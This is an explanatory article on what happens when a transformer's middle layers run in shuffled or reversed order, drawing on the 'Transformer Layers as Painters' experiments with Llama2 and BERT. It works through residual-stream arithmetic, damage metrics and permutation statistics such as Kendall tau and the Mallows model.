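# Shuffling versus reversing the middle layers of a transformer

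## What does it mean to run a transformer's layers in a different order?

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers that run one after another. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through the layers. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and the layers run in the same order throughout.

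An experimenter can take a trained model, run layer 12 before layer 11 or a whole stretch of layers back to front, and measure how much worse the model becomes. In the best-known test of this kind, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) ran the middle layers of two language models in random orders and in exact reverse. Performance declined gradually in both cases, but less with random orders. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found the opposite ranking in models for tabular data, where reversal reduced accuracy less than shuffling did. Reversal flips the order of every pair of layers relative to training, while a random order usually flips only some pairs, so a difference in damage is a clue to which layers depend on which.

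### The layer and the residual stream

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each of its layers, which many papers also call blocks, has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted sum of information from the others. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately.

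Each sublayer adds its result to the vector that came in, instead of replacing it. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the layer as two steps:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Substituting the first line into the second gives a whole layer the form x + f(x), where f(x) = attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)). Some models compute f differently. In the Pythia family of language models, the two sublayers run in parallel on the same input (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*), so f(x) is just attention(x) + feedforward(x), but the layer still has the form x + f(x).

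The running vector x is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and most later work follows this description. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream. Each layer reads it through a linear projection, which picks out certain directions, and adds its output back. Since the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, different layers can use different parts of it without interfering with each other.

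Whether a layer only adds to the stream depends on where the model applies normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Most large language models normalise the input of each sublayer, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), and the Llama models do too. The rescaling then happens inside f, so x + f(x) is exact. The original transformer and BERT, an older language model that Sun and colleagues also tested, normalise after the addition. Their layers rescale the stream as well as adding to it, so a plain running sum is only an approximation.

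A transformer's layers can be reordered because their inputs and outputs have the same shape. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a layer as something that takes a sequence of vectors and returns a new sequence of the same shape. In the original transformer, every sublayer produced 512 numbers per token. Any layer's output is therefore a valid input for any other layer, and a program can run the layers in any order without an error. Many other networks do not allow this. To delete arbitrary layers from VGG, an image classifier without residual connections, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) had to train a special version with 128 channels in every layer, as they report in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

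All the layers of a transformer have the same architecture, but each has its own weights, so they compute different functions. When a layer moves, its weights and the computation it performs move with it.

### Reversed, random and swapped

The models in these experiments are frozen, so their weights stay the same when the layers are reordered. The experiments therefore test how much a network trained in one order depends on that order. Two related papers instead trained models with unusual orders. *LayerShuffle* (2024) shuffled the layers of an image model anew for every batch of training data, so that each layer learned to handle input from any other. *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019) drew 20 random arrangements of 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sublayers and trained each from scratch; 7 of the 20 did at least as well as the average standard model.

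Sun and colleagues followed this rule except with BERT, whose standard evaluation includes a short round of further training. That training gave the model a chance to adapt, so they also ran a version in which only an added output layer could learn.

Experimenters usually leave the two ends of the stack alone, because the first few and last few layers behave differently from the rest. The layers in between are the middle layers. The affected span is the contiguous run of M layers whose order changes. Take a stack of six layers with an affected span of layers 2 to 5, so that M = 4:

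| Operation | Order of execution |
|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Reversed order | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 6 |
| Random order (one possible draw) | 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 |
| Adjacent swap of layers 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 |

In a reversed order, the span runs from its last layer to its first. In a random order, the experimenter draws the sequence by lot. Four layers have only 24 possible sequences, so a random draw from a small span will sometimes produce the original order or its reversal. Ten layers have more than 3.6 million, too many to test them all; Sun and colleagues averaged their results over ten draws. An adjacent swap, which Lad and colleagues define as running layer ℓ+1 before layer ℓ, leaves every other layer in place.

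Garcia also swaps layers that are not neighbours. Swapping layers 2 and 5 in the six-layer stack gives 1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6, which changes the order of those two layers relative to each other and to layers 3 and 4.

All of these operations run every layer exactly once, so any loss of performance must come from the order. What Garcia calls replacement instead overwrites one layer with a copy of another's weights, so the model loses one layer and runs the other twice. This tests whether one layer can do another's job. Garcia found that replacement disturbed the output at least as much as swapping the same two layers in every combination of model and layer pair that he tested.

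### A toy example with three layers

Suppose that the residual stream has only four slots and starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). Three layers act on it:

- Layer A writes 1 to slot 2 if slot 1 is 1.
- Layer B copies slot 2 to slot 3.
- Layer C always writes 1 to slot 4.

Each layer has the form x + f(x), since it only adds something to the stream. In the order A, B, C, the stream starts as (1, 0, 0, 0) and becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1, 1).

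Now run the layers in reverse. Layer C comes first and gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Layer B copies slot 2, which is still 0, so the stream does not change. Layer A then fills slot 2, too late for layer B to use it, and the result is (1, 1, 0, 1). Slot 3 is lost. The full list of orders looks like this:

| Order | Final stream | Does A run before B? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 1, 1, 1) | yes |
| A, C, B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | yes |
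| C, A, B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | yes |
| B, A, C | (1, 1, 0, 1) | no |
| B, C, A | (1, 1, 0, 1) | no |
| C, B, A | (1, 1, 0, 1) | no |

A random order therefore keeps slot 3 half the time, and the reversed order never does. In this stack, only B depends on another layer, A, so only the relative order of those two matters. How far the layers move is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The order C, A, B moves every layer and gives a perfect result, while B, A, C swaps just two adjacent layers and does as much harm as the full reversal.

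Real layers depend on earlier layers to varying degrees, so a layer that runs too early may still perform part of its function. A real layer may also add something wrong to the stream when its input is unfamiliar, whereas layer B in the toy example adds nothing.

### Should a reordered model collapse?

There is a good argument that running layers out of order should damage a transformer's output. During training, layer 6 only ever received the output of layer 5, and its weights fit that input. If it receives the output of layer 9 instead, its input is of a kind that never occurred in training. Its own output will then be off too, and so will the input to the next layer. Veit and colleagues had the same worry about deleting layers, since a deletion changes the input to every layer above it. In VGG, removing any single layer did reduce the classifier to chance.

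The opposing argument is that each layer adds its output to a running sum. Layer 6 normally receives the original vector plus the contributions of layers 1 to 5, so if it runs directly after layer 4, its input lacks only layer 5's contribution. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so what layer 2 wrote is still available to layer 20 even if some of the layers between them have changed places.

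Writing out two layers makes the disagreement precise. Let the first add f and the second add g. In the trained order the result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),

and after an adjacent swap it is

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)).

Both layers' outputs are added to the stream in either order, but after the swap g's input no longer includes f's output, and f's input now includes g's. If neither layer reads the part of the stream to which the other writes, as with layers A and C in the toy example, both expressions reduce to x + f(x) + g(x) and the swap changes nothing. Whether a model collapses or survives when its layers are reordered therefore depends on how heavily most layers rely on what the layers shortly before them wrote. The architecture permits either outcome, so only experiments on trained models can show which occurs.

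The early evidence on reordering layers came from image classifiers rather than transformers. Veit and colleagues trained a residual network of 54 blocks, each with the form x + f(x), and found that deleting a single block had almost no effect except at the few blocks that shrink the image. They then swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks. Errors rose smoothly with the amount of disorder, measured by Kendall tau, a score for how far two orderings agree. The blocks contained no attention, but the experiment showed that a trained network with residual connections can tolerate running its blocks in an order it was not trained on.

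However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components act as cleaners, which read what an earlier layer wrote and write its negative to free up space in the stream. A cleaner that runs before that layer has nothing to remove, so the layer's output stays in the stream for every layer that runs after it.

### Measuring the damage

Perplexity comes closest to what language models learn to do in training. For each token in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

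perplexity = exp(average of −ln p(actual next token))

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so equal increases in loss multiply it by equal factors. For example, a rise of 0.1 in the average loss raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent.

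KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) leaves the real text out of account and compares the altered model with the intact one. If p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and q the altered model's, then

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens y of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)).

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reordered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. When one layer's weights replace another's, Garcia treats an average below 0.05 as negligible and 0.10 or more as a sign that the two layers compute meaningfully different things. KL divergence is easy to use because it needs no correct answers, but it doesn't distinguish improvements from damage. A reordered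 model that fixed one of the original's mistakes would still score above zero. Lad and colleagues also record a simpler, related measure, the share of positions at which the altered model's most likely token is the same as the intact model's.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, need rescaling before anyone can combine them, because pure guessing earns a different mark on each. Sun and colleagues set guessing at 0 and the intact model at 1:

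scaled score = (altered model − guessing) / (intact model − guessing)

On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25 percent. If the intact model gets 65 percent and the reordered one 45 percent, the scaled score is (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.5. For the language model Llama2, Sun and colleagues report the median of five such scores, covering science questions, common sense, school mathematics, pronoun puzzles and word prediction. The median is the middle score, so it can stay high even if the model does no better than guessing on two of the tests. For BERT they report a plain average of the raw scores, so the BERT and Llama2 results are not comparable.

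## What happened when the middle layers were shuffled and when they were reversed?

Sun and colleagues found the gap between random and reversed order in tests they ran in 2024, mainly on the models Llama2-7B and BERT-Large. They published the work in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

The researchers originally wanted to know whether they could merge several layers into one larger layer. Merging makes sense only if the layers use the residual stream in a common way, so they examined what happens when layers receive each other's input. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line. Each painter receives a canvas, adds a few strokes or leaves it alone, and passes it on. If the painters change places, the picture mostly survives, although some of the background may end up on top of the foreground.

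Sun and colleagues present the painter analogy as an aid to thought, but it misleads in one respect. A late brushstroke covers earlier ones, so the order of the painters would matter even if none of them could see the canvas. Layers in a model like Llama2 add to the residual stream without covering earlier additions, so their order matters only because it changes what each layer reads.

### The models and their tests

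Llama2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers of 202 million weights each and predicts the next token from the tokens before it. BERT-Large, which Google released in 2018, has 24 layers and 340 million weights in total. It attends to text in both directions, and researchers mostly use it to classify or compare passages. Sun and colleagues also ran some experiments on the 40-layer and 80-layer versions of Llama2. An appendix compares the residual streams of the Pythia language models, which are also from 2023, and the study includes no newer models.

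Llama2 took five tests:

- ARC, a set of science exam questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles)
- HellaSwag, which tests common sense
- GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems
- WinoGrande, the pronoun puzzles
- LAMBADA, where the model predicts a word from the wider context of a passage

Sun and colleagues tested BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether two news sentences mean the same thing. They left out two other GLUE tasks because those needed too much computing.

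### Where the middle begins and ends

Before reordering whole spans, Sun and colleagues made small changes to Llama2-7B and measured the effect on LAMBADA. They skipped one layer at a time, so that layer 6, for example, received the output of layer 4. In separate runs, they swapped each layer with the next one. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic, but neither change did much harm in the middle of the stack.

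They then compared the residual stream at different depths using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors were highly similar throughout the middle of the stack, even between the fourth layer from the bottom and the fourth from the top, but differed at both ends. Sun and colleagues count two beginning layers and two ending layers in Llama2-7B, which leaves 28 in the middle. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B they see four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, the long middle, and the last one or two.

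The similarity scores alone are weak evidence that the middle layers share a common format. The stream at layer 20 is the stream at layer 10 plus what the ten layers between them added, so the two will be similar unless the additions are large. If the additions summed to a vector half as long as the original and at right angles to it, the similarity would still be about 0.89. Sun and colleagues make the related point that a low similarity is more informative than a high one. The skipping and swapping runs are better evidence because they measure whether later layers can still use the altered stream. The boundaries in those runs line up with the boundaries in the similarity scores, and Sun and colleagues treat that agreement as their stronger argument.

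They also looked for the pattern in Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, using 100 samples from LAMBADA. Even the model with 70 million weights had a clear beginning, middle and end, and the end was a single layer at every size. They report that the beginning makes up a smaller share of the layers as models grow, which is inconsistent with their conclusion that the number of beginning layers grows in proportion to depth.

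### How many layers changed places

The affected span starts at the centre of the stack, which is layer 16 in Llama2-7B and layer 12 in BERT, and grows outward in both directions. Sun and colleagues set its width with a number N, the layer where the alteration starts. The smaller N is, the wider the span. Unfortunately their descriptions imply three different widths for the same N. With T for the total number of layers, the counts for Llama2-7B (T = 32) come out as follows:

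| N | Layers N+1 to T−N, as in the account of skipping (T − 2N) | Layers N to T−N, as in the accounts of reversal and repetition (T − 2N + 1) | Count that fits their worked cases (T − 2N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 13 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The paper states that N = 15 affects a single layer and that N = 13 skips five. Only the last column agrees with both statements, and it also matches the paper's statement that N = 11 affects one layer in BERT. A discrepancy of two layers matters little for a wide span but a good deal for a narrow one, so M, the number of affected layers, is the safer measure. The plots use M.

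When M is 1, there is nothing to reorder, so the curves for random and reversed order both start at the score of the intact model. M then rises in steps of two. A span centred on layer 16 can grow to 27 layers before it reaches the beginning or ending layers of Llama2-7B. Beyond that width, lower scores partly reflect damage to layers that were never interchangeable with the middle ones, so the curves are most informative about the order of the middle layers at small and moderate values of M.

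Each width has only one reversed order, so Sun and colleagues ran it once, compared with ten draws for the random order. At M = 3 there are only six possible orders, including the original. If each order was equally likely, the chance that at least one of the ten draws left the model intact is about 84 percent. At M = 5 the chance falls to about 8 percent, and for wider spans it is negligible. The random order therefore looks slightly less harmful than it is at the narrowest spans, since its average can include runs of the unaltered model.

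### The result for reversed and random order

Both models' scores fell gradually as M grew, whether the span ran in random or reverse order. Sun and colleagues answer "Somewhat" to the question of whether layer order matters, and they describe both declines as "graceful degradation". Random order scores higher than reversed order in their plot comparing all the alterations. They suggest this is because a random order always keeps at least as much of the trained order as a full reversal does.

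The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the ranking is more certain than any estimate of the gap's size. Sun and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as graceful. They call other alterations, such as skipping an early layer, "catastrophic", but never use the word for reversal. Nain and Pickett (2024) wrote in *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, a summary for their company Emergence AI, that reversing or randomising the middle layers was "less harmful than initially expected".

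An average over ten draws can show that a typical random order does less damage than the reversal, but some individual draws may have done as much damage or more. In the three-layer toy example, the order B, A, C did exactly as much damage as the full reversal. To find out how unusual the reversed order is, an experimenter would need the score of each draw, preferably with many more than ten draws.

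Shuffling and reversing the middle layers also did less damage than skipping them. A skipped layer adds nothing to the stream, whereas a layer that runs out of place adds output computed from unfamiliar input. If that output were mostly noise, skipping the layers would have done less damage. The misplaced layers must therefore have added something useful on balance, even when every pair of them ran in the wrong order. In the toy example, the reversed stack lost slot 3 but still filled slots 2 and 4, which a stack with no layers would have left empty.

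Sun and colleagues leave a full explanation of this tolerance to future work. They suspect that residual connections during training give the layers a common format, and they propose repeating the experiments on models without such connections. Veit and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in their experiments on VGG, which has no residual connections. Sun and colleagues also want to "thaw" the reordered models by training them further, to see whether and how quickly they adjust. They expect this to improve the models' scores.

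### Where reordering stands among the other alterations

Besides skipping, Sun and colleagues tried three other ways of running the same span. In the parallel version, every layer in the span receives the same input, and the average of their outputs goes on to the rest of the model. In the looped version, that average goes back into the same parallel layers, for three passes in all. In the repeated version, copies of the centre layer's weights replace the weights of the whole span. From least to most damage, the ranking is:

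| Rank | Alteration | What happens to the affected span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looped parallel | All layers run side by side, three times over |
| 2 | Random order | Each layer runs once, in a drawn sequence |
| 3 | Reversed order | Each layer runs once, from last to first |
| 4 | Parallel | All layers run side by side, once |
| 5 | Skipping | No layer runs |
| 6 | Repeated centre layer | One layer runs as many times as the span has layers |

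The ranking has an exception when M is 1. The parallel version is then identical to the intact model, and the looped version does worse because it runs the centre layer three times.

The last row shows that the middle layers do different things, even though the models tolerate changes in their order. If the layers all did the same job, copies of one could replace the others. But repeating the centre layer quickly reduced the models to guessing, which was much worse than skipping the layers. Sun and colleagues traced the difference in Llama2-7B with the span set at N = 13. When they skipped five layers, the similarity between depths followed the same trend as in the intact model. When they repeated the centre layer, the stream drifted further from its earlier state at each pass. They compare this to a painter who keeps adding wheels to the same canvas, producing a picture unlike anything the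 later painters trained on. Garcia's replacement tests also support the conclusion that the middle layers do different things.

The fourth row is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues call it curious that the parallel version does worse than the reversed order. In the reversed order each layer at least receives input that other middle layers have worked on, while in the parallel version none does. But the two versions differ in a second way. A layer's output is x + f(x), so the average of M outputs on the same input x is

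x + (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M.

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers leaves the original x unchanged but scales each layer's contribution to 1/M of its usual size, or a fifteenth with 15 layers. The parallel version therefore gets closer to skipping the layers as the span widens, regardless of what the layers depend on. Summing the contributions would isolate the effect of order more cleanly, though the larger sum might cause other problems.

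The same arithmetic may explain part of the looped version's success. Each pass adds another 1/M of the layers' combined contribution, so about M passes would bring the total back to its normal size. Sun and colleagues tried between 1 and 28 passes and found that the best number rose roughly in proportion to M, except when the span covered nearly the whole stack (M = 29 and M = 31). Their own explanation is that a layer may contribute only when its input already contains the right material, as a painter might add wheels only once the canvas shows a car, so a second pass lets such layers contribute. Both effects could be present, and the results do not distinguish between them.

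Skipping layers saves time, and so does running them in parallel if the hardware has enough memory. Sun and colleagues estimate that the parallel version of Llama2-7B with N = 8 would need about half the usual time per step. Reordering the layers saves no time, since they still run one after another, but it helps researchers study how the layers depend on each other.

### Mathematics suffers most

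The effects differed widely between tests, which the overall score does not show. GSM8K and ARC declined most steeply under most alterations. Sun and colleagues give reversal, skipping and parallel running as examples, but not random order. HellaSwag and WinoGrande held up better. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning depends on the order of the layers, whereas a general grasp of meaning is enough for a test like HellaSwag.

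The headline curve for Llama2 shows the median of the five scores, so it can decline gracefully even if performance in mathematics falls severely. Suppose a reordered model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and LAMBADA, and 0.4 and 0.2 on ARC and GSM8K. The median is 0.7, and it would still be 0.7 if the ARC and GSM8K scores fell to zero.

It is less certain that the losses in mathematics come from the order of the layers. Skipping layers also hurt GSM8K and ARC scores the most, even though it keeps the remaining layers in order. Scores on these two tests may simply fall quickly under any disturbance. An obvious reason for GSM8K is that the model writes out a solution in several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes ten steps without error only about 60 percent of the time. Multi-step solutions cannot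 be the whole explanation, since ARC consists of exam questions and its scores also fell steeply. A better test of the authors' interpretation would be to check whether the gap between reversed and random order is wider for mathematics than for common sense, since both alterations run every layer once.

Sun and colleagues give an example of how a mathematical answer goes wrong. The problem is to find the total cost of three sets of clothes, with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact Llama2-7B multiplies each price by three and adds the results to get the correct total of $243. With the layers around the centre running in parallel (N = 14), the model sets up the same calculations but gets every one wrong. For example, it makes three pairs of shorts $50.50 instead of $49.50, and three pairs of shoes $142 instead of $126. Its final total is $192.50, although its subtotals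 add up to $263.

By the count that fits the other worked cases, that alteration affected only three of the 32 layers. The answer kept the plan of the solution but got the arithmetic wrong, so Sun and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may depend especially on layer order. However, the evidence is a single answer from a model with parallel layers, so it at most illustrates what reversal or shuffling might do.

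### How far to trust the BERT results

The main BERT curves are weaker evidence about layer order than the Llama2 curves, because they include the extra training from BERT's standard evaluation. A good score after that training could mean that the layers tolerated the new order from the start, or that the training repaired the damage. The training could also narrow the gap between two orders, if the more damaged network has more performance to regain. The appendix results for frozen BERT, where only the added output layer is trained, avoid most of this problem. That layer can still adapt to altered activations, which Llama2's fixed final layers cannot do, but it cannot change how the middle layers respond to each other.

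The looped parallel version sometimes beat the intact BERT, both with and without the extra training. Disrupting the trained computation should not improve it, so BERT scores are evidently an imperfect measure of damage. One possible reason is that BERT did not learn these tasks during its original training. The stream at the end of the intact model may therefore not be the best input for an output layer that judges grammar or sentiment, and an altered model could happen to supply a better one.

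BERT's results are also harder to compare with Llama2's because they are a plain average of raw scores, which include points earned by guessing. Suppose the intact model gets 90 percent on a yes-or-no task, guessing gets 50 and a reordered model gets 70. The raw score has dropped by less than a quarter, but the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. For the same loss of ability, BERT's decline can therefore look smaller than Llama2's, whose scores are scaled. This does not affect the ranking of random and reversed order within BERT, since both are on the same scale.

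## How far is a random order, and how far is a reversed one, from the original?

Sun and colleagues suggest that shuffling does less damage than reversal because a random order keeps at least as much of the trained order as a reversed one does. Making that precise requires a measure of how much of the trained order a sequence keeps. The choice of measure matters because reversal is the most extreme reordering possible by some measures and barely a change by others.

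### Counting inversions

An inversion is a pair of layers that run in the opposite order from training. In the random draw from the six-layer example, layers 2 to 5 ran in the order 4, 2, 5, 3. Layer 4 ran before layers 2 and 3, and layer 5 ran before layer 3, so three of the six pairs are inversions.

A span of M layers contains M(M−1)/2 pairs. The original order has no inversions (pairs in the wrong order), and the reversed order inverts every pair, so no order is further from the original by this count. The number of inversions is also the smallest number of adjacent swaps that restores the original, which is how *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) describes it. For example, the sequence 4, 2, 5, 3 takes three swaps, which give 2, 4, 5, 3; then 2, 4, 3, 5; then 2, 3, 4, 5.

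Kendall tau converts the count into a score that does not depend on the width of the span. If C is the number of pairs that keep their order and D the number of inversions, then

tau = (C − D) / (M(M−1)/2) = 1 − 4D / (M(M−1)).

The original order scores 1, the reversed order scores −1, and the sequence 4, 2, 5, 3 scores 0.

In a random order each pair is equally likely to run either way round, so on average half of the pairs are inverted and the average tau is 0. The spread around that average follows from building the order one layer at a time. Take the layers in their original sequence and insert each at a random place among those already in the list. The j-th layer has j possible places. At the end of the list it creates no inversions, and each place further forward adds one, up to j − 1. A number drawn evenly from 0 to j − 1 has variance (j² − 1)/12. The insertions are independent, so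 their variances add up, and the sum over all M layers is

variance of D = M(M−1)(2M+5)/72.

With 21 layers there are 210 pairs. A random order inverts 105 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 16.6. The reversed order inverts all 210, which is about 6.3 standard deviations above that average. Fewer than one random order in a thousand inverts even three-quarters of the pairs. Sun and colleagues used ten random orders, and the average tau of ten draws will usually be within about 0.05 of zero. Their random curve therefore describes orders with a tau near 0, and their reversed curve describes a single order at −1. The two curves give little information about the wide range of orders in between.

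An order with a tau of 0 is not necessarily random, although *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), which uses the score to grade shuffled premises in logic problems, describes 0 as a completely random order. If a span of 20 layers runs its second half before its first, with each half in its original sequence, 100 of the 190 pairs are inverted and tau is about −0.05, yet 18 of the 19 steps from one layer to the next are exactly as in training.

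### Distance and direction

That example is a reason to add two measures to the inversion count. Displacement is the number of places a layer has moved from its original position, and Spearman's footrule is the total displacement over all layers. Swapping two adjacent layers in the original order moves each by one place, so it is the smallest possible change and gives a footrule of exactly 2, as *ArrowFlow* (2026) notes in describing a classifier built from rankings.

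For an odd number of layers, the mean displacement per layer is

- (M² − 1)/(3M) for a random order, on average
- (M² − 1)/(2M) for the reversed order.

Reversing the layers moves them one and a half times as far on average as a typical random order does, about 10.5 places versus 7.0 when M = 21. Reversal also moves some layers much further than others. In Llama2-7B, a span of 21 layers centred on layer 16 covers layers 6 to 26. Reversing it moves layers 6 and 26 by 20 places each and leaves layer 16 where it was.

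A jump is a layer's original number minus that of the layer run just before it. In the sequence 4, 2, 5, 3 the jumps are −2, +3 and −2. Every jump is +1 in the original order and −1 in the reversed order. In a random order the average size of a jump, ignoring sign, is (M + 1)/3, or about 7.3 at M = 21, and forward and backward jumps are equally common.

| | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 11 | M = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
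| Inversions, reversed order | 3 | 10 | 55 | 210 |
| Inversions, random order (mean) | 1.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 105 |
| Standard deviation of the random count | 0.96 | 2.04 | 6.42 | 16.6 |
| Gap between reversed and random, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Mean displacement, random order | 0.89 | 1.60 | 3.64 | 6.98 |
| Mean displacement, reversed order | 1.33 | 2.40 | 5.45 | 10.48 |
| Mean jump size, random order | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7.33 |
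| Mean jump size, reversed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reversing a span of 21 layers flips the order of every pair of layers, but all 20 neighbouring pairs stay next to each other. Shuffling the span leaves about half of all pairs in their original order, but on average only about two of the 20 neighbouring pairs stay next to each other, and one of those two is flipped.

Experiments are needed to tell whether inversion count or jump size matters for a trained network. If a layer mostly needs certain earlier layers to have run at some point before it, the inversion count should predict the damage, and reversal should be the worst order. If a layer instead needs its immediate input to come from a layer of similar depth, the jump size should predict the damage, and reversal could be milder than shuffling.

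An experimenter could separate the effects of jump size and direction with very little extra work by running each random order and its mirror image, the same sequence from back to front. Mirroring keeps the size of every jump but flips the direction of every pair, so an order with a tau of 0.3 becomes one with a tau of −0.3. Any consistent difference in score between an order and its mirror image must come from direction. The original and reversed orders are the most extreme such pair.

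### Very short spans

The gap between random and reversed order is hard to interpret when the span is short. With three layers, the possible orders are:

| Order | Inversions | Tau | Mean displacement | Mean jump size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
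| 3, 2, 1 (reversed) | 3 | −1 | 1.33 | 1 |

At M = 3, one random order in six is the original and one in six is the reversal. The average over random draws can therefore include both the intact model and the reversal that experimenters compare with that average. Discarding the draws that reproduce the original would raise the mean number of inversions from 1.5 to 1.8.

Chance also matters more when the span is short. At M = 3 the average tau of ten draws has a standard deviation of about 0.2, four times that at M = 21, so one experimenter's ten random orders could be noticeably closer to the original than another's. For spans of three or four layers, it would be better to run every possible order and report each score.

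### How much disorder the image-network experiment covered

Veit and colleagues describe the effect of swapping blocks in their image classifier, which they trained on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, as "modest and smooth". But their plot of error against tau runs only from 1 down to about 0.84, which is far from a random order and even farther from a reversed one. If they computed tau over all 54 blocks, which have 1,431 pairs, their most disordered networks had only about 114 inversions. A random order would have about 716 on average, and a reversed one would have all 1,431.

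The experiment could not have reversed the whole network, because Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks with compatible dimensions and left out the blocks that shrink the image. In the standard design of this network, the blocks form three groups of 18, and the first block of each later group shrinks the image. Assuming that design, reversing the movable blocks within each group would invert 425 pairs and give a tau of about 0.41, while shuffling them completely within each group would give about 0.70 on average. Their most disordered networks were therefore a little over halfway from the original order to a complete shuffle within the groups.

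Comparing these values with the Llama2 results requires care because tau depends on which layers are counted. Reversing 21 of the 32 layers in Llama2-7B gives a tau of −1 over the affected span. Over the whole stack, which has 496 pairs, tau is 0.15 because all pairs involving the other 11 layers keep their order. A whole-stack tau of 0.84 corresponds to shuffling about 13 layers of Llama2-7B or reversing about nine. The amount of disorder in the image experiment therefore overlaps with that of the narrower spans in the transformer experiments, although mild disorder across a whole network may not do the same damage as severe disorder concentrated in the middle.

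Tau also doesn't show which pairs are inverted. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street had taken apart a network of 48 residual blocks, and the task was to put the pieces back in order. After reassembling the individual blocks, Park guessed a starting order, then went repeatedly through the neighbouring pairs and kept each swap that brought the network's predictions closer to the original ones. Each adjacent swap changes the number of inversions by exactly one, so the number of swaps he kept is an upper limit on the inversions in his starting order.

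Park's first guess sorted the blocks by the typical size of what each one adds to its input. It had a mean squared error of 0.037 and took 122 swaps to repair. Another guess, which sorted them by the size of their output weights, had about twice the error, 0.076, but took only 72 swaps. With 1,128 pairs of blocks, these counts imply a tau of at least 0.78 for the first order and at least 0.87 for the second. These are only lower bounds, so they don't settle which order has the higher tau. But if most swaps removed an inversion, as seems likely, the second order was closer to the original despite its larger error. Park leaves the reason open, but his own approximation suggests one. It makes the effect of exchanging two blocks proportional to the product of the sizes of their additions, so an inversion between two blocks with large additions would do more damage than several between blocks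 with small ones.

### A family of orders between the original and its reversal

Random draws cluster around a tau of 0, and the reversal is a single order at −1. To find out what happens elsewhere, an experimenter needs a way to draw orders with a chosen amount of disorder. The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, does this with one parameter, θ (theta). An order with D inversions has probability

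P(order) = e^(−θD) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−θD) over all possible orders, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. When θ is large and positive, orders with many inversions are very unlikely, and the draws stay close to the original. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, which is ordinary shuffling. When θ is negative, orders with more inversions are more likely, and as θ falls the draws approach the full reversal.

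With three layers and θ = 1, for example, the original order comes up about 49 percent of the time and the reversal about 2 percent. For a span of 21 layers, the formula that Mayer Martins and colleagues give for the mean number of inversions leads to these values:

| θ | Mean inversions (of 210) | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 0.25 |
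| 0 | 105 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 131 | −0.25 |
| −0.2 | 152 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 199 | −0.89 |

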